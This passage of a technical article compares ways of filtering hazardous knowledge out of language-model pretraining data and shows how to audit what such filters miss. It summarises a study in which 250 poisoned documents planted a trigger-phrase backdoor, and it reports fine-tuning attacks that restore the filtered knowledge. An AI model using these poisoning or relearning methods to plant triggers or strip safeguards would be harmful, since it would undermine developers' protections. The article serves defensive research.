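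2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual, by four standard deviations or more. Requiring two features helped to exclude biochemistry, which often sets off general health features.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that set off at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This captures the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

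Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the labels were used to train a much smaller classifier. Its training set had 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from a pool of 128,000 documents.

The classifier needs context from both directions, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. It is a simple classifier fitted to the combined internal activity of two small language models, one trained to read from left to right and the other from right to left. With 224 million parameters in each model, it had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages outside the training set. The same kind of classifier built on ModernBERT-large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for their filter, scored 0.812.

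Their document classifier used the same pair of models, with whole-document labels from Claude Sonnet 4, and had an F1 score of 0.941. The higher score doesn't prove that judging documents is easier, because the two scores measure agreement with different labels. Some token labels are wrong, so the token classifier loses points when it correctly disagrees with them. Glarou and Jaggi also classified FineWeb-Edu documents as medical or not. They used a simpler model and their own labels, and their F1 score was 0.78.

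#### Documents longer than the classifier's window

Rathi and Radford use classifiers that take blocks of 1,024 tokens, but they don't explain in their paper how they scored longer documents. This matters little for the token classifier, because it scores each token separately and the pipeline can run it on one block after another without combining scores. However, tokens near the edge of a block have less context, and the classifier can't use a definition from an earlier block.

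Anyone who copies the method has to choose an aggregation rule for the document classifier. Glarou and Jaggi cut each document into chunks, turned each chunk into a list of numbers representing its content, and classified the average of the lists. Every token contributes to that average, but the harmless chunks of the tile paper would dilute the recipe, just as they do when a filter averages chunk scores.

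### How many documents are mixed

Rathi and Radford ran their token classifier over the corpus to see how medical text is distributed. About 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than 10% medical. The remaining 40% had some medical tokens, but no more than 10%.

The classifier probably flagged some of those tokens by mistake. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless token in 200 would flag about five in a harmless 1,000-token page, so few such pages would have no flagged tokens. The true share of mixed documents is therefore probably lower than these figures.

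Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but the autoencoder labels marked only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, dropping them would discard harmless text equal to about 9% of the corpus. It would also leave medical tokens in up to 59% of documents, which contain too few for the classifier to flag them.

Real hazards should be much rarer than medicine on educational web pages. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, dropping those documents removes about 0.1% of the corpus, even if most of the text in each is harmless. The main reasons to filter tokens are therefore to lose less text to false positives and to catch short passages in documents that would otherwise pass, and saving the harmless text in hazardous documents matters less.

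### Token filtering compared with document filtering

Rathi and Radford first trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Filtering tokens consistently did better than filtering documents. For the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology papers.

They then compared models of different sizes by *compute slowdown*, which is the compute used to train a model on filtered data divided by the compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same medical loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

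The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less certain than the smaller one. When developers scale training data in proportion to model size, compute grows with roughly the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model took about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the main series, and the estimate appears to depend on extending the trend beyond the measured range. The large gap between the two methods matters more than the exact number.

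Measuring loss also favors token filtering, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, because loss masking acts directly on the loss. They therefore also tested the largest models on question answering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered model on one of those sets and on a medical subset of a general benchmark. Their scores dropped slightly in biology and did not change noticeably in other subjects.

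Claude Sonnet 4 judged the models' free-form answers to common health questions. Token filtering made the answers about ten times less likely to be correct according to one passage of the paper, and up to 20 times less likely according to another. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model also named food but listed the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

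Finally, they fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which alters a finished model so that its internal activity on an unwanted subject becomes close to random. At the largest size:

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
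| Loss masking | 3 times |
| Token removal | 13 times |

Undoing token removal took more than four times as much fine-tuning as undoing loss masking. This fits the warning that a model can learn something from text it reads only as context.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that token removal was harder to undo than document filtering, but by a smaller margin. In their one-billion-parameter models, undoing token removal took 2.2 times as much medical text as undoing document filtering, compared with nearly nine times in the earlier results. The studies used different model sizes, training methods and thresholds, so it is unclear why the ratios differ.

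### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Developers usually want a model to decline hazardous questions even if it does not know the answers, since a made-up answer can also cause harm. Earlier research on toxic language suggested that filtering could make declining harder, because a model that has read little toxic text is worse at recognising it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. They then asked the models new questions of both kinds, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

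- The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.
- The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and did not start refusing ordinary requests.
- The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

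They suggest that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish text that resembles its training data from text that doesn't, which is easier than judging whether a sentence is toxic. Document filtering may make that distinction harder because it leaves medical tokens scattered through the documents it keeps.

The result may not carry over to a narrow hazard. Medicine has a large vocabulary that token filtering removes almost everywhere, whereas a recipe for Tessaly blue uses ordinary words about clay, kilns and temperatures. Token-filtered models were also worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. It may therefore be hard to teach such a model to refuse some questions in a filtered field and answer others.

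### The case for dropping whole documents

Dropping documents is simple. It produces an ordinary corpus that works with any training code, and the developer can share it without sharing the hazardous text. Loss masking leaves the hazardous text in the stored data, so anyone who obtains the data also obtains that text.

Token filtering also ties the hazard labels to one *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Rathi and Radford had to transfer their labels from Gemma's tokenizer to their own, and they labelled a token medical if any part of it had been labelled medical under Gemma's. A developer who changes tokenizers later would have to convert the labels or rerun the classifier.

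Masked tokens still take up space in the training sequence. *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training* reports that methods designed to improve a model by skipping unhelpful tokens had not made training faster in practice. One reason is that standard machine-learning software does not support this skipping efficiently. The wasted compute is trivial for a few hazardous passages, but it would matter to a developer who masks a fifth of the corpus.

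#### Could a model work out what is missing?

A model trained on the tile paper without its recipe might still learn part of the recipe from the surrounding text. The paper may report that a mix with 55% blue frit gave the deepest colour, and a later table may list the kiln settings. A placeholder also shows the recipe's position and length. Dropping the whole paper removes all of these clues, although other documents may contain them too.

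There is little direct evidence on whether models fill in the gaps left by removed text. Rathi and Radford caution that loss masking could teach a model about hidden tokens, citing research on models that infer facts from hints scattered through their training data. But their own comparison of masking with removal shows only that reading the flagged text as context helps the model, not whether the model can infer that text without seeing it.

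The removal results suggest that the surrounding text revealed little about medicine. The models trained with removal read the unflagged half of medical documents, yet knew less medicine than the document-filtered models, which never read those documents. But the tests measured knowledge of a broad field, so they are weak evidence about whether context would reveal a single recipe. A model could fail a medical exam and still infer one missing temperature from the sentences around it.

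A direct test would be easy to run with an invented subject, such as "Tessaly blue". A researcher could write documents about it and make two training sets, one with only the recipe hidden and one with every document containing the recipe removed. They could then fine-tune a model on each set and ask both models for the proportions and firing temperature.

Until someone runs such a test, the choice can depend on the filter's confidence. If a second model confirms that a document contains hazardous instructions, dropping the whole document removes the surrounding clues as well as the instructions, and loses little text overall because confirmed cases should be rare. If the first classifier flags one chunk of a long book and the second model's result is uncertain, the flag is probably a mistake, and cutting only that chunk and its neighbours keeps the rest of the book.

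### Training against the removed documents

Documents that a filter removes can still be useful in training. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of FineWeb-Edu and then used the most medical of them to push the model away from medicine. They call this suppression during pretraining, or DETER.

The experiments used *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the next token less likely. In the main experiments, the model took one gradient-ascent step on medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps on the filtered corpus. This increased training compute by about 2% and memory by a third to a half.

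Filtering and suppression used different thresholds on the same classifier. Filtering removed the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. This caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. Suppression used only the top 5%, where precision was 94%, because suppressing a harmless document would train the model against useful knowledge.

The table shows results for models with about a billion parameters. The loss columns give the change from a model trained on unfiltered data, and a higher number means worse predictions. The last column gives the amount of medical text that brought a model's loss on medical papers down to the unfiltered model's level. RMU was applied on top of document filtering here.

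| Method | Loss on general web text | Loss on biology questions | Loss on medical questions | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering and suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

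Suppression took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone and did less harm to the model's performance in biology than token removal or RMU. The advantage grew with model size, from three times at 113 million parameters to four times at 224 million and 13.5 times at 521 million.

The general-text column may slightly understate how well token removal performs. Glarou and Jaggi measured it on documents that had passed the document filter, and some of those contain medical tokens that the token-filtered model never learned to predict.

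The protection is still small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model, and an attacker could collect that much from a few hundred papers. After fine-tuning continued to 16 million tokens, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one. Each model was pretrained only once, and suppression was not tested together with token filtering.

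Suppression without filtering also made medicine harder to relearn, but combining the two gave a much better balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. They tested both versions only at 113 million parameters, and suggest that filtering may matter more in larger models, which could have enough capacity to keep medical knowledge learned from unfiltered text despite the suppression.

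Suppression can also target whole documents or only certain tokens. In the smallest models, suppressing only the medical tokens did less damage to biology performance than suppressing whole documents, but undoing it took 2.4 to 2.9 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, compared with 3.1 times for whole documents. Those documents were already mostly medical, whereas nearly 99% of the tile paper is about roofs. Suppressing the whole paper would mainly make the model worse at predicting text about roofs, so a developer would need to suppress only the recipe.

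Suppression can act directly only on text that the classifier found. If the filter misses the tile paper, the model trains on the recipe as usual, and suppression helps only if pushing the model away from other recipes also weakens what it learns from this one. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression spread beyond the documents they used, raising the loss on medical papers and exam questions from other sources. They did not test whether it protects against a hazardous passage that stays in the training data.

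## Testing a filter for missed passages

A filter can only remove text that it recognises, so a developer has to measure separately how much it misses. Developers usually sum up a classifier in a single F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score covers the whole test set, so it barely changes when a filter fails on a small group of documents. Suppose a test set contains 950 short hazardous documents and 50 long ones. A filter that catches 95% of each group with 95% precision has an F1 score of 0.95. Another filter has the same precision and catches 95% of the short documents but only 25% of the long ones. Its F1 score is 0.93, and a developer could easily attribute the difference to chance.

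### What one score leaves out

An F1 score also applies to only one threshold. Glarou and Jaggi give precision and recall for the same medical classifier at different thresholds. The F1 scores in the first and last rows and the precision in the middle row are calculated from their figures.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the top 5% of tokens | 51% | 94% | 0.66 |
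| Gives the best F1 | 85% | About 72% | 0.78 |
| Removes the top 20% of tokens | 99% | 45% | 0.62 |

Of the three thresholds, the one with the best F1 leaves 15% of medical documents in the training data, and the one with the worst F1 leaves 1%. The classifier's AUROC is 0.98 whichever threshold is chosen, because it measures how often the classifier scores a random hazardous document above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

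A combined score can also hide that one component is failing. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a safety classifier that compares each prompt with 100 labelled examples in two ways. One component uses a language model's internal activity, and the other uses a small text encoder that reads only 256 tokens. On a content-safety benchmark, the first component's AUROC fell from 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000. The combined score's AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.

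The encoder still performed well on long prompts because the harmful topic ran throughout each one. With one of the two language models, its AUROC was 0.83 on the first 256 tokens, 0.83 on a middle stretch and 0.81 on the last. Like virology papers, prompts of this kind can't show whether truncation makes a filter miss harmful passages.

### Anthropic's experiment with six methods

The two-step filter that Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic is the clearest case of one that scored well in testing but did not work well. In an August 2025 experiment, they compared six ways of scoring documents for information about CBRN weapons.

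| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model trained on labelled examples |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules about harmful content |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Measures how much better a model trained on harmful documents predicts the text than an ordinary model does |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, but with harmful documents supplied in the prompt |
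| FastText | A very cheap classifier that learns from pairs of neighbouring words |
| Named entities | The density of dangerous names from a list |

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. For the harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For the harmful documents, a version of the model without the usual refusals answered questions from the WMDP benchmark. The F1 scores mentioned earlier, 0.96 for the prompted classifier and 0.94 for the fine-tuned one, come from this test. They did not score the named-entity search this way because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

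They then compared the cheaper fine-tuned classifier alone with two combinations, one adding the prompted classifier as a second step and the other adding the named-entity search. For each filter they trained pairs of language models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

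Adding the named-entity search did not consistently improve the filter, and adding the prompted classifier cancelled the filter's benefit. The fine-tuned classifier alone produced the drop in WMDP accuracy described earlier, from 33.7% ± 0.4 to 30.8% ± 0.4 (chance is 25%).

Besides the mismatch between real and synthetic documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that the line between harmful and harmless content may be too subtle to describe in instructions, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. Length and format are also plausible explanations, because answers to exam questions are probably short, cleanly formatted and about one subject, but the experiment did not test either.

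A developer could separate these explanations by scoring the same synthetic answers alone, then inside long documents, then in text extracted from PDFs. If the prompted classifier's recall stayed the same in all three, length and format would be unlikely causes. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their filter flagged and found them correctly classified, but that checks precision and can't reveal missed passages.

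### Planting passages in real documents

The most direct test is to put passages into documents at known positions and count how many the filter catches. The passages need to be harmless, but the classifier must still treat them as hazardous. A passage about Tessaly blue would not work, because a hazard classifier was not trained on the term and should ignore it.

A developer can plant passages from a proxy domain that the classifier already recognises, such as published dual-use biology. This tests the real classifier, though some of the surrounding documents may contain similar material. The developer can instead train a copy of the classifier to recognise invented recipes and add the recipes' names to a copy of the blocklist. This makes the labels certain, but a made-up name may be easier to recognise than a real hazard. The copied classifier also needs the same kind of training labels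 as the original, or it won't reproduce the original's weaknesses.

The test passages should go into the source files before extraction. A developer can add a page to a PDF, a table to a supplement or a comment to a script, then run the whole pipeline on a separate copy of the data so that the planted text never reaches training. Pasting the passages into extracted text would skip the extraction step, which might damage many of them.

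| What varies | Example values | Results that point to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the way through | Recall collapses beyond a fixed number of tokens, which suggests truncation |
| Document length | 2,000, 8,000, 30,000 and 100,000 tokens | Recall falls at every depth as documents get longer, which suggests dilution, averaging or a higher threshold for long documents |
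| Passage length | 100, 400 and 1,600 tokens | The filter catches only the longer passages, which suggests that its chunks are too long |
| Format | Running text, table, footnote, code and scanned page | Recall is low in one format, which suggests damaged text or too few training examples |

Testing every combination gives 300 cells. With 200 documents in each, the test needs 60,000 documents containing about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the size of the pretraining corpus O'Brien and colleagues used.

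If the filter catches 90% of the passages in a cell of 200, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2 percentage points, so the true recall is probably between 86% and 94%. A difference of five points between two cells could easily be chance, and in about 15 of 300 cells the measured recall will be more than two standard errors from the true value. A trend across several neighbouring cells is better evidence than low recall in one cell. Averaging over passage length and format gives 3,000 documents for each pair of depth and document length, which reduces the standard error to about half a point.

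The test should use many different passages, because 200 copies of one recipe would mostly measure how the classifier handles that recipe. It should also record each passage's exact starting token. If misses cluster among passages that cross a chunk boundary, the developer needs more overlap between chunks.

#### Controls and surrounding text

Two controls make the results easier to interpret. Scoring each passage alone shows whether the classifier recognises it at all. Scoring each document without the passage shows whether the filter would have removed the document anyway. If so, that document can't be used to test whether the filter detects the passage.

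To prepare the surrounding text for *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu cut Wikipedia articles into pieces, ran several safety classifiers on each piece, and discarded any that even one classifier flagged as unsafe. This keeps stray harmful text from making a classifier look better than it is. But a developer who tests only on such clean documents will underestimate the false positive rate, which should be measured on ordinary, unscreened documents.

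They also surrounded each harmful example with random text in one version and text on a similar subject in another. A hazard test could likewise plant the Tessaly blue recipe in papers about roofs and in ceramics handbooks. Dilution will probably hurt detection more in the roofing papers, while the handbooks will test whether the classifier can tell the recipe from ordinary pottery instructions.

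Their results also suggest that the test should include passages that are very small relative to the document. The classifiers caught 73.7% of cases on average when harmful text made up at least half of a prompt, but only 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

Planted passages may still be easier to find than real ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser built their inputs from unrelated sentences and acknowledge that this may help a model, because it doesn't have to follow harmful content through a coherent text. A language model could rewrite each recipe in the style of its host document to reduce this advantage. Half of the passages could also leave out the pigment's name, because the models Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested found openly harmful sentences more reliably than ones that only implied harm.

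### Comparing the XML and PDF of the same paper

Planted passages can't reproduce every layout problem in real papers. Where an archive such as PubMed Central provides both XML and PDF versions of a paper, a developer can run the filter on both and compare the results. The text should come from the extraction software used for the training corpus.

Suppose the developer tests 400 papers that experts have labelled as containing the proxy knowledge:

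| | PDF text flagged | PDF text kept |
|---|---|---|
| **XML text flagged** | 340 | 40 |
| **XML text kept** | 8 | 12 |

Recall is 95% on the XML and 87% on the PDFs. The filter gave the same verdict on both formats for 352 papers, so the difference in recall comes entirely from the other 48. The standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so a gap of eight points is unlikely to be chance.

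Someone should then read the PDF text of the 40 papers that the filter caught only as XML. If extraction dropped the hazardous passage, keeping the paper did no harm. If the passage is there but damaged, the filter can miss hazardous content in damaged text. Someone should also check the eight papers that the filter caught only as PDF text, since the XML may have left out a table or supplement that the PDF included.

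This comparison overrepresents papers that began as digital files, because many old scans have no XML. A developer can partly correct for this by turning the PDF pages into images, degrading the images as some extraction benchmarks do, and extracting the text again.

### Auditing the documents that the filter kept

The tests above can reveal only the kinds of failure the developer thought to include. Reading a random sample of kept documents can reveal others, but hazardous documents are so rare that finding none in the sample is weak evidence that the filter missed none.

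If a share p of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3 / n, the largest hazardous share that is still plausible if the sample contains none.

| Documents read, with no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed documents in a corpus of 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4 million |
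| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 40,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 4,000 |

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on a corpus of about this size. A reader who finds no misses in 3,000 kept documents therefore can't rule out 400,000 hazardous documents in the training data. If the reader finds one miss, the limit rises to about 0.16%, or 640,000 documents.

Finding no hazardous documents in a sample of what the filter kept may not show that the filter works. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous before filtering, a sample of 3,000 from the unfiltered corpus has a 74% chance of containing none. The developer should also audit a sample of the same size from the removed documents, which at least shows whether the filter catches anything hazardous.

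The limit also assumes that the reader never overlooks a hazardous passage. If readers catch only 80% of them and find none in a sample of 3,000 documents, the limit on the miss rate rises to 0.125%. An average web page takes four minutes to read, so reading 3,000 documents takes about 200 hours, and reading 300,000 would take about 20,000 hours.

#### Sampling by length

A random sample of documents contains few long ones. If a larger corpus had the same mixture as the example corpus of 990 web pages and 10 books, a sample of 3,000 documents would include about 30 books. Even if no misses were found in those 30 books, the miss rate among books could still be nearly 10%.

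If the developer divides the corpus into five length groups and draws 600 documents from each, the limit falls to 0.5% in every group. The developer estimates misses in the whole corpus by multiplying each group's miss rate by its number of documents and adding the results.

Reading 600 whole books would take about 2,000 hours. A large language model could read every chunk instead and pass the most suspicious passages to a person, but the audit would miss any hazardous passages the model missed. Planting some hazardous passages in the audit sample would show how many the model misses.

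#### Sampling near the threshold

Documents that scored just below the threshold are much more likely to be hazardous than a random document. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a million kept documents scored between 0.25 and 0.5. A reader finds 30 hazardous documents in a sample of 1,500 from this group, which suggests about 20,000 in the whole group. The developer can use this figure to estimate how many more hazardous documents a lower threshold would catch.

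It sets no upper limit on misses elsewhere. If the reader finds none in 1,500 of the other 399 million documents, 800,000 of those documents could still be misses. If the filter read only the opening of the tile paper, the paper would score 0.02 and fall in that larger group.

Documents that never reached the classifier have no score, so testers can't sample the ones near its threshold. In the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, these documents made up about 92% of the corpus. Testers can instead read documents with exactly one blocklist match, since one more match would have sent them to the classifier.

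#### Using a second classifier to find misses

Rescoring a sample with a larger classifier can help readers find documents that a smaller one misjudged. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes two classifiers for selecting useful factual documents, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Their overall classification scores were similar, but they ranked documents very differently. Adding documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 improved the trained model most consistently, so the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text.

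A hazard filter that made the same mistake would keep dangerous text instead of losing useful text. Running the larger classifier on the entire corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, but an audit needs only a sample. Both classifiers should read the whole document, because if they read the same 8,192 tokens, they will both miss any hazardous passage outside them.

The AliceAI team also traced known useful web pages through its pipeline. Of the top search results, 35% reached the final corpus, the filters discarded 24%, and 41% had never been collected. A hazard team could instead trace pages it wants removed, using a list of known proxy papers, and record for each one whether the crawl missed it, extraction lost it, the blocklist passed it, the classifier kept it or the filter removed it.

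### What published filters report

No published paper on a hazard filter for pretraining data appears to report recall by both document length and format. O'Brien and colleagues had a test set of 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 contained the proxy knowledge: 2,444 original papers, 7,338 rewritten versions and 1,027 web documents. They report the blocklist's 98% recall only as an overall figure, although they could have split the original papers alone into five length groups of nearly 500 each.

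*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes HarmFormer, a classifier for harmful web pages. It had an F1 score of 85%, and its recall for the most harmful category was 81%. Training it on 1,024 tokens per page instead of 512 raised the F1 score by two points, but that score also covers pages that fit in 512 tokens, for which the longer window makes no difference.

Researchers who build safety classifiers for chatbots have come closer to this kind of test by measuring errors at different response lengths. *TRACE* (2026) divides harmful and safe chatbot responses separately into five equal groups by length, then measures recall on the harmful groups and the false positive rate on the safe ones. It warns that the overall false positive rate can hide a concentration of false positives in long responses.

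Results in *AprielGuard* suggest how large that effect can be. The chunked prompt detector described earlier flags an input if any 512-token chunk scores high. On public benchmarks, it caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 17% of safe inputs. On records of AI agents at work, some as long as 32,000 tokens, it caught 75% of attacks but wrongly flagged 71% of safe inputs. The two sets differ in content as well as length, so length may not explain the whole increase in false flags.

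The same paper has one of the few test sets made specifically of long inputs, with 282 items of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports and conversations. The team inserted harmful text at various depths, including in metadata and comment threads. AprielGuard caught 96% of unsafe items, but only 78% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Its training data included inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, which may be why it did well.

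The team varied both length and depth in this set, but the paper gives only totals. The set is also too small for a detailed breakdown. Only 39 items are between 16,000 and 24,000 tokens, and if half of them are harmful, a recall of 90% in that group would have a standard error of nearly seven percentage points. LongGuard, with 30,400 inputs, is large enough, but its harmful examples are chatbot prompts and responses, so a developer would have to build a comparable set for hazardous scientific text.

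### Figures an outside reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who can't inspect the corpus can still ask the developer for a short set of numbers.

| Figure | What it helps the reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Share of training tokens that the classifier read, for each source | How much text the filter skipped because of truncation or the blocklist |
| Recall, precision and false positive rate at the threshold used for the final corpus | Whether the headline score describes the filter that the developer ran |
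| Recall on planted passages by depth, document length, passage length and format, with the number of documents in each cell | Where the filter misses passages, and how certain the figures are |
| False positive rate by length, and the share of tokens removed | Whether the filter is discarding books and long papers |
| Recall on XML and PDF versions of the same papers | How much extraction damage affects the filter |
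| Number of kept documents audited, how the developer chose them and how many misses readers found | The highest miss rate that the audit leaves plausible |
| Who labelled the test set, and how often their labels matched an expert's | How far to trust every other figure |

How the documents were labelled can change how a reviewer interprets the other test results. Glarou and Jaggi labelled their documents with a language model, then checked it against 300 documents they had labelled by hand. The language model's F1 score was 0.89, so some of their classifier's apparent errors were probably labelling mistakes.

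When comparing two filters, the reviewer should ask for recall at the same removal rate, because a filter can appear to have better recall just by removing more text. Rathi and Radford compared classifiers this way, setting each one's threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens.

The share of tokens the filter reads is the easiest figure for a developer to provide, because counting tokens requires no labels. If the filter reads 55% of tokens, no test score on short documents can show that it is safe to rely on.

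## What a missed passage does to the trained model

How much a developer should spend on closing blind spots depends on what the model learns from the text that gets through. A filter that misses one hazardous document in twenty may still be adequate if the model must see a subject thousands of times in training before it can use the knowledge, but the filter fails if a few times are enough.

### What happens when some labels are wrong

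Rathi and Radford measured the effect of bad labels by adding errors on purpose. They took the labels from their best token classifier, switched some of them at random from medical to non-medical or the reverse, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the altered labels. The classifier already disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, so its accuracy, a, was 0.89. If the researchers then switch a share r of the labels, the total error rate is:

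1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The two subtracted terms are the fractions of labels that end up correct, either because they were right and left unchanged or because they were wrong and switched. Switching 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Switching half of them raises it to 50%, the same as random guessing.

Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors changed little when it was high, presumably because filtering was already providing little protection. A developer with a good classifier therefore has more to gain from fixing its remaining errors than a developer with a poor one.

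*Beyond Data Filtering* found a similar pattern in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The paper treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove and let a fixed share of the Spanish stories past the filter. The model became much better at predicting Spanish once the filter missed even a small share. But 1% of the Spanish text was about 7 million tokens, far more than a few hazardous recipes would supply.

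### Why a blind spot may do more harm than random errors

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous recipes of 400 tokens each, and a token filter misses 5% of the hazardous tokens, for a recall of 95%. If the misses are random, the model trains on about 20 scattered tokens from each recipe and never gets a complete one. If the filter skips supplements, and 50 of the recipes are in supplements, it also misses 5% of the hazardous tokens, but the model trains on 50 complete recipes.

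A filter with a blind spot also misses the same kind of content every time. Supplements tend to hold detailed methods, so the recipes that get through may be more useful than the ones the filter catches. The label-switching experiment had no such pattern, so it may understate the harm.

An estimate based on random filter errors could also overstate the harm from a blind spot in one respect. Random errors let through a little of everything, which improves the model's predictions across the whole subject. If the filter has a blind spot, the model might learn 50 recipes and nothing about the rest of the subject, and its score on a broad test of the subject would barely change. A developer who relies on such a test could conclude that the filter worked.

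### Making up for a weak classifier with a low threshold

Rathi and Radford argue that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer sets the threshold low enough and trains a large enough model. Such a filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the harmless text, but larger models learn more from each example, so they can acquire the harmless knowledge from the text that remains.

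In a test of loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters, the models trained on more heavily filtered data came closer, as they grew, to the goal of knowing little medicine and plenty about everything else. At any given size, however, heavier filtering worsened performance in every area, and a developer would need more compute to make up the difference.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the experiment varied the threshold of the best classifier, so it didn't directly test a poor one. When the removal rate was held constant, better classifiers still made better filters. Second, the classifier in the experiment scored every token, whereas lowering the threshold can't catch a recipe that the classifier never reads.

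If large models can learn harmless subjects from the little text that survives an aggressive filter, they may also be able to learn hazardous subjects from the little text that a filter misses.

### How many times a model must read something

None of these filtering experiments measures how many times a procedure must appear in the training data before a model can repeat it. Research on *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour, offers indirect evidence. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever the trigger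 appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a second experiment, the team trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and their share of the data hardly mattered.

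If models acquire hazardous knowledge in the same way, the number of documents that a filter misses matters more than its recall. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hazardous:

| Corpus | Hazardous documents | Missed at 95% recall | Recall needed to miss no more than 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million documents | 40,000 | 2,000 | 99.4% |
| 8 billion documents | 800,000 | 40,000 | 99.97% |

A developer who moves to a larger corpus and keeps the same filter would therefore let through 20 times as many hazardous documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* similarly concludes from the poisoning results that larger models need more accurate classifiers for the same protection.

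However, 250 is not a safe limit for hazardous documents. A recipe may take more documents to learn, because it has many details to get right, while the poisoned documents all taught one simple association. The 2,000 missed documents would also cover many different procedures, so each might appear only a few times. On the other hand, gibberish after a trigger is unlike anything in ordinary text, whereas a model trained on many documents about kilns has already learned most of what it needs to make Tessaly blue. It might learn the missing proportions and temperature from very few exposures.

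#### What fine-tuning attacks suggest

Fine-tuning attacks provide another estimate, because they show how much text it takes to teach a filtered model the subject it missed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the WMDP-Bio benchmark's papers of proxy knowledge, going through the set twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 training steps. They ran the attack four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice training only a small add-on, which needs less compute.

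The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by safeguards added after pretraining. They still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the other safeguards.

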